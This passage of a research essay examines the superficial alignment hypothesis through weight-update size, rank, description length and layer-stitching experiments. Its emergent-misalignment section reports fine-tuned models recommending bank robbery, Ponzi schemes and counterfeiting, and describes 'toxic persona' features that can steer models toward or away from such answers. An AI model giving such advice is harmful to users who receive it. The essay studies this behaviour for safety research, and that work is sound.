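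That limit is about 14% of a typical weight in the 4096 × 4096 matrix used as an example earlier, where an update of 1.6% could overturn an output. The real total was surely lower, since weights don't move in the same direction at every step. But with ten times as many passes through the same thousand examples, at the same learning rates, the limit would be ten times higher. Small datasets usually go with short training runs, so a small dataset makes a small update more likely, but anyone with both sets of weights can measure the update directly.

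### What a small change can do

The inference from small change to style appears in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026). The paper summarises the superficial alignment hypothesis as the claim that alignment mainly alters style, then says that it is "further supported" by Li and Kim's hypothesis about safety, which "attributes safety gains to small reorientations of decision directions". This inference assumes that small internal changes can affect only form, but a small reorientation that makes a model refuse a request changes what the user gets.

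Their own mathematics is a good argument against that premise. Let $S$ be the probability that a model's answer to some prompt will be an aligned one. If training adds a small amount $\Delta z$ to the model's scores for the first token, then approximately

$$\Delta S \approx S(1 - S)\,(\pi^+ - \pi^-) \cdot \Delta z$$

where $\pi^+$ is the distribution of first tokens among answers that turn out aligned, and $\pi^-$ the distribution among those that don't. The effect is largest when the model is undecided and when the two kinds of answer open differently. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request half the time, and refusals never share an opening with compliant answers. Raising the scores of the refusing openings by 1 makes it refuse 73% of the time. Huang and colleagues say themselves that their result explains how such localised shifts can change behaviour globally.

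A small change can also alter a fact and leave the style untouched. In the following constructed example, some matrix $W$ receives the vector $k$ whenever a text asks for the capital of France, and its output $Wk$ leads the later layers to write "Paris". Let $v$ be an output that would lead them to write "Lyon". The edit

$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

has rank one, and multiplying it out shows that $W'k = v$. Inputs at right angles to $k$ give the same output as before. The model now writes "The capital of France is Lyon" in the same tone and layout as always, so only the content has changed. In a real network the edit would probably spill over a little, because an input as long as $k$ with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to it would get a tenth of the change.

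The size of an update still matters. If an update is small enough in every direction and every layer, the model's answers will stay nearly the same in both style and content, so a small update doesn't favour one kind of change over the other.

Sometimes the measure of size doesn't work. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* presents the rank of an update as especially relevant to alignment because of the style hypothesis. The idea is that a low rank suggests a small, targeted change. The paper counts the singular values larger than 1% of the largest one. By this count, a supervised fine-tuning update had 97% of full rank, while the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, which is pure noise, had 99.6%. The count barely distinguishes training from noise, so it is a poor basis for conclusions about style.

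One could also argue that if the required change is small, little data should be enough to learn it. Statistics gives this some backing. In the smallest experiment by Morris and colleagues, 13 numbers of 16 bits each controlled the whole update, so there were $2^{208}$ possible updates. A standard bound says that given

$$m \ge \frac{208 \ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

randomly drawn examples, every one of these updates will score within $\varepsilon$ of its true accuracy, with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For a margin of 10 points and a probability of 95%, $m$ is about 7,400. For all 7.6 billion weights, the same formula demands about 4 trillion. The bound is extremely pessimistic for large models, which obviously manage with less, but it is right that a small update needs fewer examples to avoid overfitting.

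Restricting training to small updates doesn't guarantee that a good one exists, or that training will find it. To infer that a small change needs little training, we must also assume that the change is easy to find, which can be far from true. A combination lock opens with a few digits, but someone who doesn't know them may have to try thousands of combinations. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's update was sparse, yet it took thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

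### If alignment did change only style

*LIMA* argues that if fine-tuning mainly teaches style, a small dataset should be enough. This is probably the best of the six arguments. It assumes that style is easy to learn, which is plausible for the usual style of an assistant because pretraining text already contains lists, polite openings and direct answers. The assumption also fits Raghavendra and colleagues' mathematics experiment, in which formatting errors nearly stopped falling after 100 examples.

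Not every stylistic difference can be learned from a few examples. Imagine a company that has assigned each of its million customers one of two greetings, "Hello" or "Hi", by tossing a coin. The difference between the greetings is almost purely stylistic, but a model can't infer one customer's greeting from the others. If each training example covers one customer, reaching 95% accuracy takes about 900,000 examples, since the model will guess right for about half of the remaining 100,000. Choosing the examples more carefully doesn't reduce that number.

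The remaining argument goes from style to small change, and assumes that similar answers require similar weights. A simple network shows why they don't. Take two matrices with a ReLU between them, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone:

$$y = W_2\, \text{ReLU}(W_1 x)$$

Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2} W_2\right) \text{ReLU}(2 W_1 x) = W_2\, \text{ReLU}(W_1 x) = y$$

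for every input. Doubling the first matrix and halving the second changes every non-zero weight, with a relative norm of 100% in one matrix and 50% in the other. The network's behaviour does not change at all. Rounding makes no difference either, because in a format like bfloat16 doubling and halving normally affect only the exponent. Llama models use a more complicated layer than this, but it contains a matrix whose output only multiplies another signal, so doubling that matrix and halving the next one works there too.

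Ordinary training is unlikely to make this change. Multiplying the first matrix by any positive number and dividing the second by the same number leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is always perpendicular to the curve these rescalings trace out. It is therefore reasonable to expect a slight change in style to come with a modest change in the weights. But this is an expectation about how training behaves, and measurements often don't match it. For example, Zhu and colleagues' two models were equally good at mathematics, although training had changed far more weights in one than in the other.

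This argument is even weaker when applied to activations. If content means statements and recommendations, a model that starts giving the same answers in Finnish has changed only their form. But it now has to predict different tokens, so its activations near the output must change a great deal.

### Emergent misalignment

The clearest real counterexample to several of these premises is training that makes models worse. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with answers that contained security flaws and did not point them out. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they named emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 preregistered questions.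 When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the experiment at OpenAI. They had GPT-4o generate 6,000 user requests in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with wrong answers, and then fine-tuned GPT-4o on this data. Training on any one field produced broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers had slightly more effect than absurd ones. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned only on bad car-maintenance advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers had a similar effect on a reasoning model.

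The dataset was small, with six thousand examples from a single narrow field. Its size and variety would have been very poor predictors of how much the model's advice would change.

A small update was a poor guide too. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues that goes down to a rank-one adapter on a single weight matrix. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, varied the rank directly. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 insecure-code examples with adapters on all its linear layers and counted answers that were both coherent and misaligned:

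| Update | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights trained | about 0.3% |

The most restricted update had the broadest effect. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a general tendency towards harm that the model already has, which takes less capacity. With more capacity, the model would learn the narrow skill without changing its other behaviour. Consistent with this, insecure code became more common at rank 64, although the increase across ranks was uneven.

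The pattern did not appear in the 7B and 14B versions of the model, where misalignment was rare at every rank. Training all the weights on 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice made about 22% of answers misaligned, so full training doesn't reliably prevent emergent misalignment. Raising the rank therefore doesn't consistently increase or decrease misalignment. Still, a rank-one update that makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions refutes the premise that small changes affect only form.

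### A villain is more than a tone of voice

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million entries, trained on activations from pretraining text. They picked the 1,000 entries whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, and added each to the original model's activations to see which made it misaligned. Ten stood out, and the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", responds mostly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They call such entries persona features because the entries seem to represent a character with consistent traits.

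Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could also return misaligned models to nearly their normal rates of misaligned answers. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the likely sources of these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

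Several of the ten features represent sarcasm, and the toxic persona makes GPT-4o write like a comically evil character, so a defender of the style-only claim might reply that a persona is a style. Nadaf tested a version of this idea in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He had the model read the same answers twice, with the speaker described beforehand as dangerously reckless in one case and carefully cautious in the other. From the differences in activations, he extracted a small set of persona directions. He extracted style directions in the same way. About 82% of what the persona directions covered lay outside the style directions.

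The remaining overlap is still more than 100 times what chance would produce, so style is part of the persona. But the persona directions also affect behaviour. Removing them from the activations throughout training on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. With the persona directions removed, however, the model also failed to learn the narrow task, so it is unclear how specific the intervention is. These results all come from one model. Unlike in Betley and colleagues' experiments, training this model on insecure code was no more harmful than training it on the same code presented as teaching material.

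Comparing the answers settles the matter more simply. Advising someone to rob a bank is a different recommendation from advising them to find freelance work, whatever the tone.

The weaker version of the style-only claim, that the base model could readily have produced the content, holds up much better. If the persona features come from pretraining, fine-tuning on insecure code selects a bad character the model could already play rather than teaching it new bad behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that this isn't the whole explanation. In its experiments, the fine-tuned models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same character, so training seems to have damaged their ability to represent characters as well as favouring a bad one.

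Reversing the effect took even less data than causing it. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after its training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. That is 140 examples, though the paper gives the number as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

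This is alignment in the ordinary sense, and it took very few examples to change the content of the model's answers. But it may not have undone everything, because models with similar scores can still differ internally. Huang and colleagues trained models towards misaligned behaviour, trained them back until their scores roughly matched the original model's, and then repeated the bad training. The longer the initial bad training had lasted, the faster the misalignment returned, even though all the models behaved about equally well before the repeat. Wang and colleagues found that when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, the toxic persona feature was already more active, although their test still found no misaligned answers.

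### What could have worked and what training did

Another mistake is to infer how training aligned a model from what would be enough to align it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* describes the reasoning behind much of the early evidence this way: "because alignment can be achieved through superficial methods, it is hypothesized to be superficial". Even if a superficial method can align a model, training may have aligned it in a different way.

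Lin and colleagues showed that a prompt with three examples could bring a base model's scores close to a tuned model's, and wrote that this "further substantiates" the hypothesis. The prompt changes no weights, so concluding that tuning also changes the model only slightly requires assuming that two methods with similar scores change the model in similar ways. The parametric view that Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe has the same gap. It rests on how few parameters need to change, but training can change more parameters than it needs to. For instance, rank-one adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even though the updates from full fine-tuning have nearly full rank.

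Drake and Eberstadt's experiment shows that studying a rank-one adapter can mislead us about even the direction of full fine-tuning's effect. They measured whether fine-tuning moved the model's activations towards the misaligned persona. The adapter moved them towards it, with a cosine similarity of 0.17, while full fine-tuning on the same data moved them slightly away, with a cosine similarity of −0.10.

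Training only the last layer, as Chen and colleagues did, reduces the problem because the new layer imitates the predictions of a real aligned model, but it does not remove the problem. Their result shows how much of the chat model's behaviour a change to the last layer can reproduce, whereas the actual chat training could change every layer. They also attached their correction to a model that had lost its safety training through harmful fine-tuning, and recovered 88% of the effect of alignment. This makes the correction a useful repair, but because it works even on a model with a different history, its success does not show what alignment originally did.

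The small-data claim is only that some small set of examples would be enough for alignment, so showing that alignment can work with few examples is the right evidence for it. The small-change and style-only claims are about how an actual aligned model differs from the base model it was made from. An alternative method that gets the same score can help researchers decide what to look for, but the evidence for these two claims has to come from the aligned model itself.

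### All eight combinations

If no claim implies another, each of the eight combinations of true and false should be possible. The table gives a case for each combination. Here the claims apply to any kind of fine-tuning, and "small data" means fewer than 10,000 examples. "Small change" refers to rank in the rank-one case and to the share of weights changed in the others.

All four rows in which the small-data claim is false are constructed cases, because a real training run that used a lot of data can't prove that fewer, better-chosen examples would have failed. If a model must instead learn a million choices made by coin toss, no selection of examples can reduce the data needed. Those choices amount to a million bits, which could in principle fit into a million of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights, or about 0.01% of them.

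Real models come close to some of these rows. *Tülu 3 8B* went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, each on far more than 10,000 examples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning left only 6.8% of the weights unchanged, while DPO left 76.0% unchanged. The medical-advice case is real, but its large weight change is inferred from other models trained in the same way.

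| Small data | Small change | Style only | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Constructed: 50 examples teach a model to end every answer with "I hope this helps", and only a few thousand weights change |
| True | True | False | Actual: Drake and Eberstadt's rank-one adapter, trained on 6,000 insecure-code examples, makes 10.4% of answers misaligned |
| True | False | True | Constructed: the model learns the same closing phrase, and someone then doubles and halves matrices in every layer |
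| True | False | False | Actual: Drake and Eberstadt's training of all weights on 7,049 pieces of bad medical advice makes about 22% of answers misaligned |
| False | True | True | Constructed: a model learns which of two greetings a coin toss assigned to each of a million customers |
| False | True | False | Constructed: a model learns which of a million customers won a prize by coin toss, and tells them so |
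| False | False | True | Constructed: the model learns the greetings, and someone then doubles and halves matrices in every layer |
| False | False | False | Constructed: the model learns the prize winners, and someone then doubles and halves matrices in every layer |

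## Description length as a common measure

If none of the three claims implies another, researchers can test them separately or look for something they have in common. In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a single quantity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches a target score on a task, given the model's weights. They think the arguments for the hypothesis only look unrelated because words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never defined in it.

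### Tasks and programs

A task $T$ consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution $p$ over the inputs, and a scoring function $S$ that grades each answer. In grade-school mathematics, $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The score of a program $P$ is its average grade:

$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[S(x, P(x))]$$

Task complexity at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

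$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta \,\}$$

The program must be self-contained. To solve 90% of GSM8K without a language model, it would have to include everything needed to understand English, plan a solution and do the arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. Conditional task complexity gives the program the model's weights $\theta$ for free:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

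where $P_\theta$ is the program with access to the weights. The difference $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the information the model contains about the task. A model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b$, which means that some program of at most $b$ bits gets it to a score of $\delta$. The superficial alignment hypothesis then says that for many useful tasks with a high $C(T_\delta)$, a pretrained model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable with a small $b$ and a high $\delta$.

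This is related to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No algorithm can compute either one, but any working program sets an upper limit. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use Python and don't count the code of existing libraries.

### Examples, adapters and prompts as programs

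The programs come in three kinds. The first contains a prompt with a few examples and sometimes a description of the task, as in URIAL. The second contains training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs. The third contains the trained weights of a LoRA adapter.

The model itself compresses prompts and training examples. A text to which it assigns probability $q$ takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits, since the program can use the same model to decode it. A 200-token solution takes 200 bits if the model assigns each token a probability of 50%, but about 30 bits if it assigns each token 90%. A training program decodes each batch with a model already trained on the earlier ones, so later examples tend to take fewer bits.

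Ordinary adapters don't get this reduction in description length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count 16 bits per number, so a rank-one adapter for a single 4096 × 4096 matrix takes 131,072 bits. One variant also learns how many bits to use for each number.

They tried many programs of each kind and recorded the best score at each length. The best programs were mostly prompts at the shortest lengths, programs that trained on a subset of the data at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest. This order partly reflects the adapters they chose. They didn't test anything like the 13-number update that raised mathematics scores in an earlier experiment, which would add only 208 bits to its script, though that update started from an instruction-tuned model.

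### What a few hundred bytes can do

The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, all taken at the end of the first stage of pretraining. This excludes the mid-training that makes many other "base" models hard to interpret. Some of the results were:

| Task | Model | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Olmo3 32B | 4,358 bits (545 bytes) | 72.2% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Olmo3 32B | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
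| Mathematics (GSM8K) | Olmo3 7B | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) | 67.6% |
| English to French (FLORES) | Olmo3 7B | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.43 BLEU |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Olmo3 7B | 25 million bits (3.1 megabytes) | 68.5% |

Without adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. In translation, Olmo3 7B scored 22.63 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference version.

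The shortest programs are mostly Python code. A script that runs the base model without any examples takes 2,952 bits, and one that adds a prompt takes 3,704. If the 4,358-bit program uses a prompt, as most of the shortest ones do, its examples take up only 654 bits, or about 82 bytes. A constant of a few thousand bits hardly matters when comparing megabytes, but here it is most of the total, and more concise code would lower it.

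Still, a 4,358-bit program is too short to get 72% of the GSM8K test set right simply by storing the answers. The set has 1,319 problems, so that would take about 4,800 bits even at 5 bits per answer. Description length also has an advantage over the earlier steering and token-swapping experiments, because a helper model that could pass on answers would count towards the program's length.

In a typical query from IFEval, the instruction-following benchmark, the model must explain a concept while following a rule, such as using only lowercase letters or no commas. An automatic check tests only whether the response follows the rule. This is almost purely a test of form, yet Olmo3 7B needed five times as many bits to reach its best score there as in mathematics. This doesn't prove that form takes more information, because the two scores aren't on a common scale and both program lengths are upper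 limits. But it doesn't support the idea that a short program means a change of style.

### Before and after post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared randomly initialised, pretrained and post-trained versions of the two smaller models. Pretraining raised the best scores they could get with Olmo3 7B from 1.1% to 67.6% on GSM8K and from 26.6% to 68.5% on IFEval. The 26.6% reached from random starting weights suggests that some IFEval rules are easy to satisfy without knowing any language.

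Post-training raised SmolLM3's best scores further, from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. It also made the programs much shorter. Pretrained Olmo3 7B needed programs of millions of bits to reach its best scores, but for the post-trained models, programs longer than about 10,000 bits scored little better. Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe this as a collapse in complexity by several orders of magnitude.

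They note in a footnote that the post-training data of both models included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could partly explain the drop. They therefore ran the same comparison on translation and on e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

A second problem is the starting point of the drop. Pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of the model at 16 bits per weight, so the program presumably contains a complete fine-tuned copy. But the copy was trained on a dataset of about 30 million bits, by the paper's figure. If the training run is reproducible, a program containing the data and the training script could rebuild the same copy at less than a thousandth of the length. The program's size is therefore probably an artefact of how the researchers wrote it.

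The drop also can't show that post-training surfaced something the model had already learned, which is how they interpret it. If post-training had taught the task from scratch, the post-trained model would need only a short program too. For any base model and its post-trained version,

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{\text{base}}) \le C(T_\delta \mid \theta_{\text{post}}) + K(\theta_{\text{post}} \mid \theta_{\text{base}})$$

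up to a small overhead, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that turns the base weights into the post-trained ones. A true drop of five million bits would thus mean that post-training wrote at least about five million bits into the weights, which counts against calling it superficial, if anything. The measured drop doesn't establish even that, because the base model's complexity is only an upper limit and a shorter program may exist. To support the hypothesis, one needs a short program for the base model itself, like the 545 bytes for Olmo3 32B.

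### Replies to earlier work

Raghavendra and colleagues, and Lambert, objected to the hypothesis because scores keep rising with more fine-tuning data. If the base model already had the capability, they reasoned, a few examples should bring it close to its maximum score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis has to specify a performance level $\delta$, since very high scores on some tasks may require arbitrarily large amounts of information. For Olmo3 32B, a 151-kilobyte program reached 78.4% in mathematics, and much longer programs scored hardly any higher.

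This is correct, but it lets a defender of the hypothesis answer any failure by lowering $\delta$ or allowing a larger $b$. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they see no principled threshold for "superficial", so they report the whole curve and let readers judge. Their paper presents the results as evidence for the hypothesis, while Laubrock cites it, alongside Raghavendra and colleagues' work, as a qualification of the hypothesis.

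Lambert's objection goes beyond saturation, and counting bits doesn't settle the rest of it. In his newsletter Interconnects, he calls the hypothesis wrong because post-training has "far outgrown" the idea that it is just about a model's tone. He gives long chains of thought as an example of how style now works on top of behaviour.

Their next reply concerns compressed weight updates. BitDelta, the method of Liu and colleagues, takes the difference $\Delta$ between the fine-tuned and base versions of each matrix and keeps only the signs:

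$$\Delta \approx \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\Delta)$$

BitDelta moves every weight in a matrix of the base model up or down by the same amount $\alpha$, which requires storing one bit per weight and one number for the whole matrix. It then adjusts the values of $\alpha$ to bring the compressed model's outputs as close as possible to those of the original fine-tuned model. Scores on TruthfulQA and GSM8K came within one or two points of the original's, and MT-Bench scores within 0.1 to 0.2. The method worked after supervised fine-tuning, after RLHF and after training for longer contexts. Slides for *Delta-CoMe*, a competing method, report that BitDelta failed in mathematics and code. Both reports could be true, because a general chat model may gain little in mathematics from fine-tuning, leaving little for compression to remove.

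One bit per weight adds up to 375 megabytes for a model with 3 billion weights. The largest fine-tuning dataset used by Vergara-Browne and colleagues takes up about 4 megabytes, so storing the data describes the same training in about a hundredth of the space. The researchers write that the one-bit result "understates" the information fine-tuning adds, but their figures show that it overstates the amount.

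Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply last to Chen and colleagues, who trained only a model's output layer and counted whatever it could not reproduce as deep. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried this with Olmo3 7B on GSM8K and got programs that were neither short nor accurate. The length is unsurprising, since at 16 bits per number, the 131 million numbers in Chen and colleagues' smaller correction for Llama 2 would take up 262 megabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also see no reason to restrict "superficial" to knowledge that a linear layer can extract. Their reply shows that "deep" in Chen and colleagues' sense can't mean "needs a lot of new information", because a few hundred bytes can be enough for a suitable model to solve most of GSM8K. It doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' measurements, since they weren't looking for short programs.

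### The bits in an update

Research on compressing adapters suggests why storing weights is such a wasteful way to write these programs. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, trained adapters and then compressed them as far as possible. If $L_0$ is the base model's loss on held-out examples, $L_{\text{raw}}$ the loss with the full adapter and $L_r$ the loss with the adapter compressed to $r$ bits per number, the share of the gain that survives is

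$$\text{Retain}(r) = \frac{L_0 - L_r}{L_0 - L_{\text{raw}}}$$

The behavioural rate is the smallest $r$ that keeps 90% of the gain.

One experiment used data containing a known amount of information. A model learned one of 16 labels for each of 128 items, so fully random labels contained 128 × 4 = 512 bits. Simpler labelling rules reduced this to as little as 4 bits. The number of bits needed to encode the labels while the model learned them ranked the five versions correctly and was 1.1 to 3.5 times the true value. The size of the compressed adapter had no simple relationship to the amount of information. This favours training programs over adapter programs as estimates of how much a model has to learn. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) also suggests that 16 bits per adapter parameter may be too many. An adapter for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model stored about 2 bits of random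 text per parameter, although its true capacity may be higher.

David and colleagues also found that the same data can need very different rates in different models. Keeping 90% of the gain from mathematics training took 0.41 bits per number in Qwen2.5-7B but 1.03 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was already specialised in mathematics. They conclude that people often conflate the amount of training data, the size of the update and the number of bits the new behaviour requires, which are different quantities even when all three are measured in bits.

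Training programs have a weakness of their own, because they pay for every detail of their examples, including wording that no other example shares. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, remove that part:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the number of bits needed to encode example $i$ with the model trained on the earlier ones, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average number needed to encode a new example with the final model. If 1,000 examples take an average of 60 bits each during training, and new ones still take 50 bits each afterwards, the training program contains 60,000 bits of data but the model has learned only 10,000 bits that carry over. Donoway and colleagues argue that neither description length nor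 the number of examples cleanly separates eliciting a capability from teaching one. In their toy models, learning a format appears as a brief early phase distinct from acquiring a capability, a distinction that task complexity does not capture.

### Short programs that change content

Vergara-Browne and colleagues unify the data, parametric and inference-control views, which correspond roughly to the small-data claim, the small-change claim and in-context alignment, respectively. They don't include the style-only claim, and their measure can't replace it.

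A short program can change content completely. A prompt that tells a model to recommend the opposite of what the evidence supports is about a dozen words long and might cost 100 bits. Conversely, a change of pure form can take a long program. In the earlier example of a million customers with greetings assigned by coin toss, 95% accuracy requires at least

$$10^6 \times \big(1 + 0.05 \log_2 0.05 + 0.95 \log_2 0.95\big) \approx 714{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

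or about 89 kilobytes, more than 150 times the length of the program that took Olmo3 32B to 72.2%.

Program length is also a poor measure of how much the model changes internally. A program with eight training examples may alter most of the weights, while one with a long prompt alters none. The shortest program also need not resemble the developers' actual training. David and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems paired with the reasoning for other problems, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. When they removed half of the adapter's directions and reduced the rest to one bit per number, accuracy rose to 82.9%. The shorter description produced a better model than the full update, so we can infer little from its length about the full update's effect.

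Description length also leaves out computation. If a script makes a model attempt checkable problems and learn from the results, only the code and the problems count, even if the script runs for months. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026), which measures information relative to a language model, draws on a definition by Leonid Levin that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Under that definition, running a million times longer adds only about 20 bits, so training that takes few bits to describe may still require a lot of computation.

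Finally, none of the tasks tests refusals or honesty, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues prefer the word "adapted" to "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety research. They do suggest that safety researchers could measure how much a model's published weights shorten the shortest program for a dangerous task. But this requires $C(T_\delta)$, the length without any model, which they call difficult to estimate and did not measure for any task. Their experiments therefore show that short programs are enough once the model is available, but they only assume that the tasks were complex without it.

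## Experiments that tell the three claims apart

Most of the evidence for the three claims comes from different models, trained on different data and scored on different tests. An experiment that can decide between the claims needs one base model, one target behaviour and one test. For every trained version, researchers must record the number of training examples, the size of the internal change, and separate scores for form and content.

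The experiments also have to separate factors that ordinary training changes together. Researchers can train on a small dataset for as many steps as on a large one, which varies the amount of data but not the amount of training. They can relabel the same examples to change the content while keeping the format and quantity fixed. They can also restrict every answer to a single word, which leaves almost no room for style.

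### Who wrote this text?

The closest existing case is a November 2026 preprint by Laubrock, at the University of Potsdam. He asked language models whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. He compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions.

The models had to answer "Mensch" (human) or "KI" (AI). Laubrock measured how strongly each model preferred one word to the other:

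$$dv = \log P(\text{KI}) - \log P(\text{Mensch})$$

From this he computed the AUC, the probability that a random AI text has a higher $dv$ than a random human text, and converted it into a sensitivity:

$$d' = \sqrt{2} \cdot z(\text{AUC})$$

Here $z$ turns a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A $d'$ of 0 is guessing, and a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 76%. A negative value means that the model rates human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A general tendency to answer "human" lowers $dv$ equally for all texts, so it doesn't affect $d'$.

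Linear probes on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies did as well or better, so the information was mostly ordinary vocabulary and style. The models' own answers were often near or below chance. With the same prompt, the post-trained model had a lower $d'$ than its base model in 14 of 18 comparisons, and the average change was −0.34. The largest drop was for Gemma 3 12B on the summaries, from 1.64 to 0.68, lowering the AUC from about 88% to 68%.

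Laubrock then moved probes between the base and post-trained versions. At the positions of the text itself, the probes lost at most 0.15 of $d'$ on average at any depth. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Many of the newspaper and summary probes were near-perfect, so they could hardly have shown a small loss at the text positions. The chats are the better test, and the largest loss there was 0.16.

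### Exchanging layers and activations

To find where the change in the answers came from, Laubrock combined parts of two versions of the same model. The first method, model stitching, has four steps:

1. Run the prompt through the first $\ell$ layers of one version.
2. Pass the resulting activations, unchanged, to the remaining layers of the other version.
3. Compute $d'$ from the answers of this hybrid.
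4. Repeat with other values of $\ell$, and with the two versions swapped.

According to *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, using a trained layer to connect the two halves. Later researchers found that even separately trained networks can be stitched with little loss. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that such success shows only that one half can use the other's output, so it can hide real differences. Laubrock's two versions came from the same pretrained weights, so he needed no connecting layer. He wanted to see which layers bring the change with them, not to prove that the versions are similar.

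Activation patching locates the change within the prompt as well:

1. Run one version, the donor, on the prompt and store its activations after layer $k$.
2. Run the other version, the recipient, on the same prompt up to layer $k$.
3. Replace the recipient's activations with the donor's, but only at chosen positions, such as those of the text.
4. Let the recipient's remaining layers finish, and compute $d'$.

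The table gives results for the textbook summaries and Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model with 32 layers, before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

| Model | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 |
| SFT | −0.04 |
| *Stitching* | |
| First 8 layers base, the rest SFT | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers SFT, the rest base | −0.50 |
| *Patching after layer 16* | |
| SFT, with base activations for the text | −0.11 |
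| Base, with SFT activations for the text | 0.43 |
| SFT, with base activations after the text | 0.41 |
| Base, with SFT activations after the text | −0.42 |

The first eight layers determined the result. If fine-tuning had changed only the final stage, the upper layers would have determined it. In OLMo 2 7B, where fine-tuning lowered $d'$ from −0.12 to −0.50, six early SFT layers were enough to produce the whole drop. This is unexpected, since Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work that places instruction-following in the final layers. By the middle of the network, the difference was in the activations at the question and the answer cue, which come after the text. Replacing the text's own activations at that depth had almost no effect.

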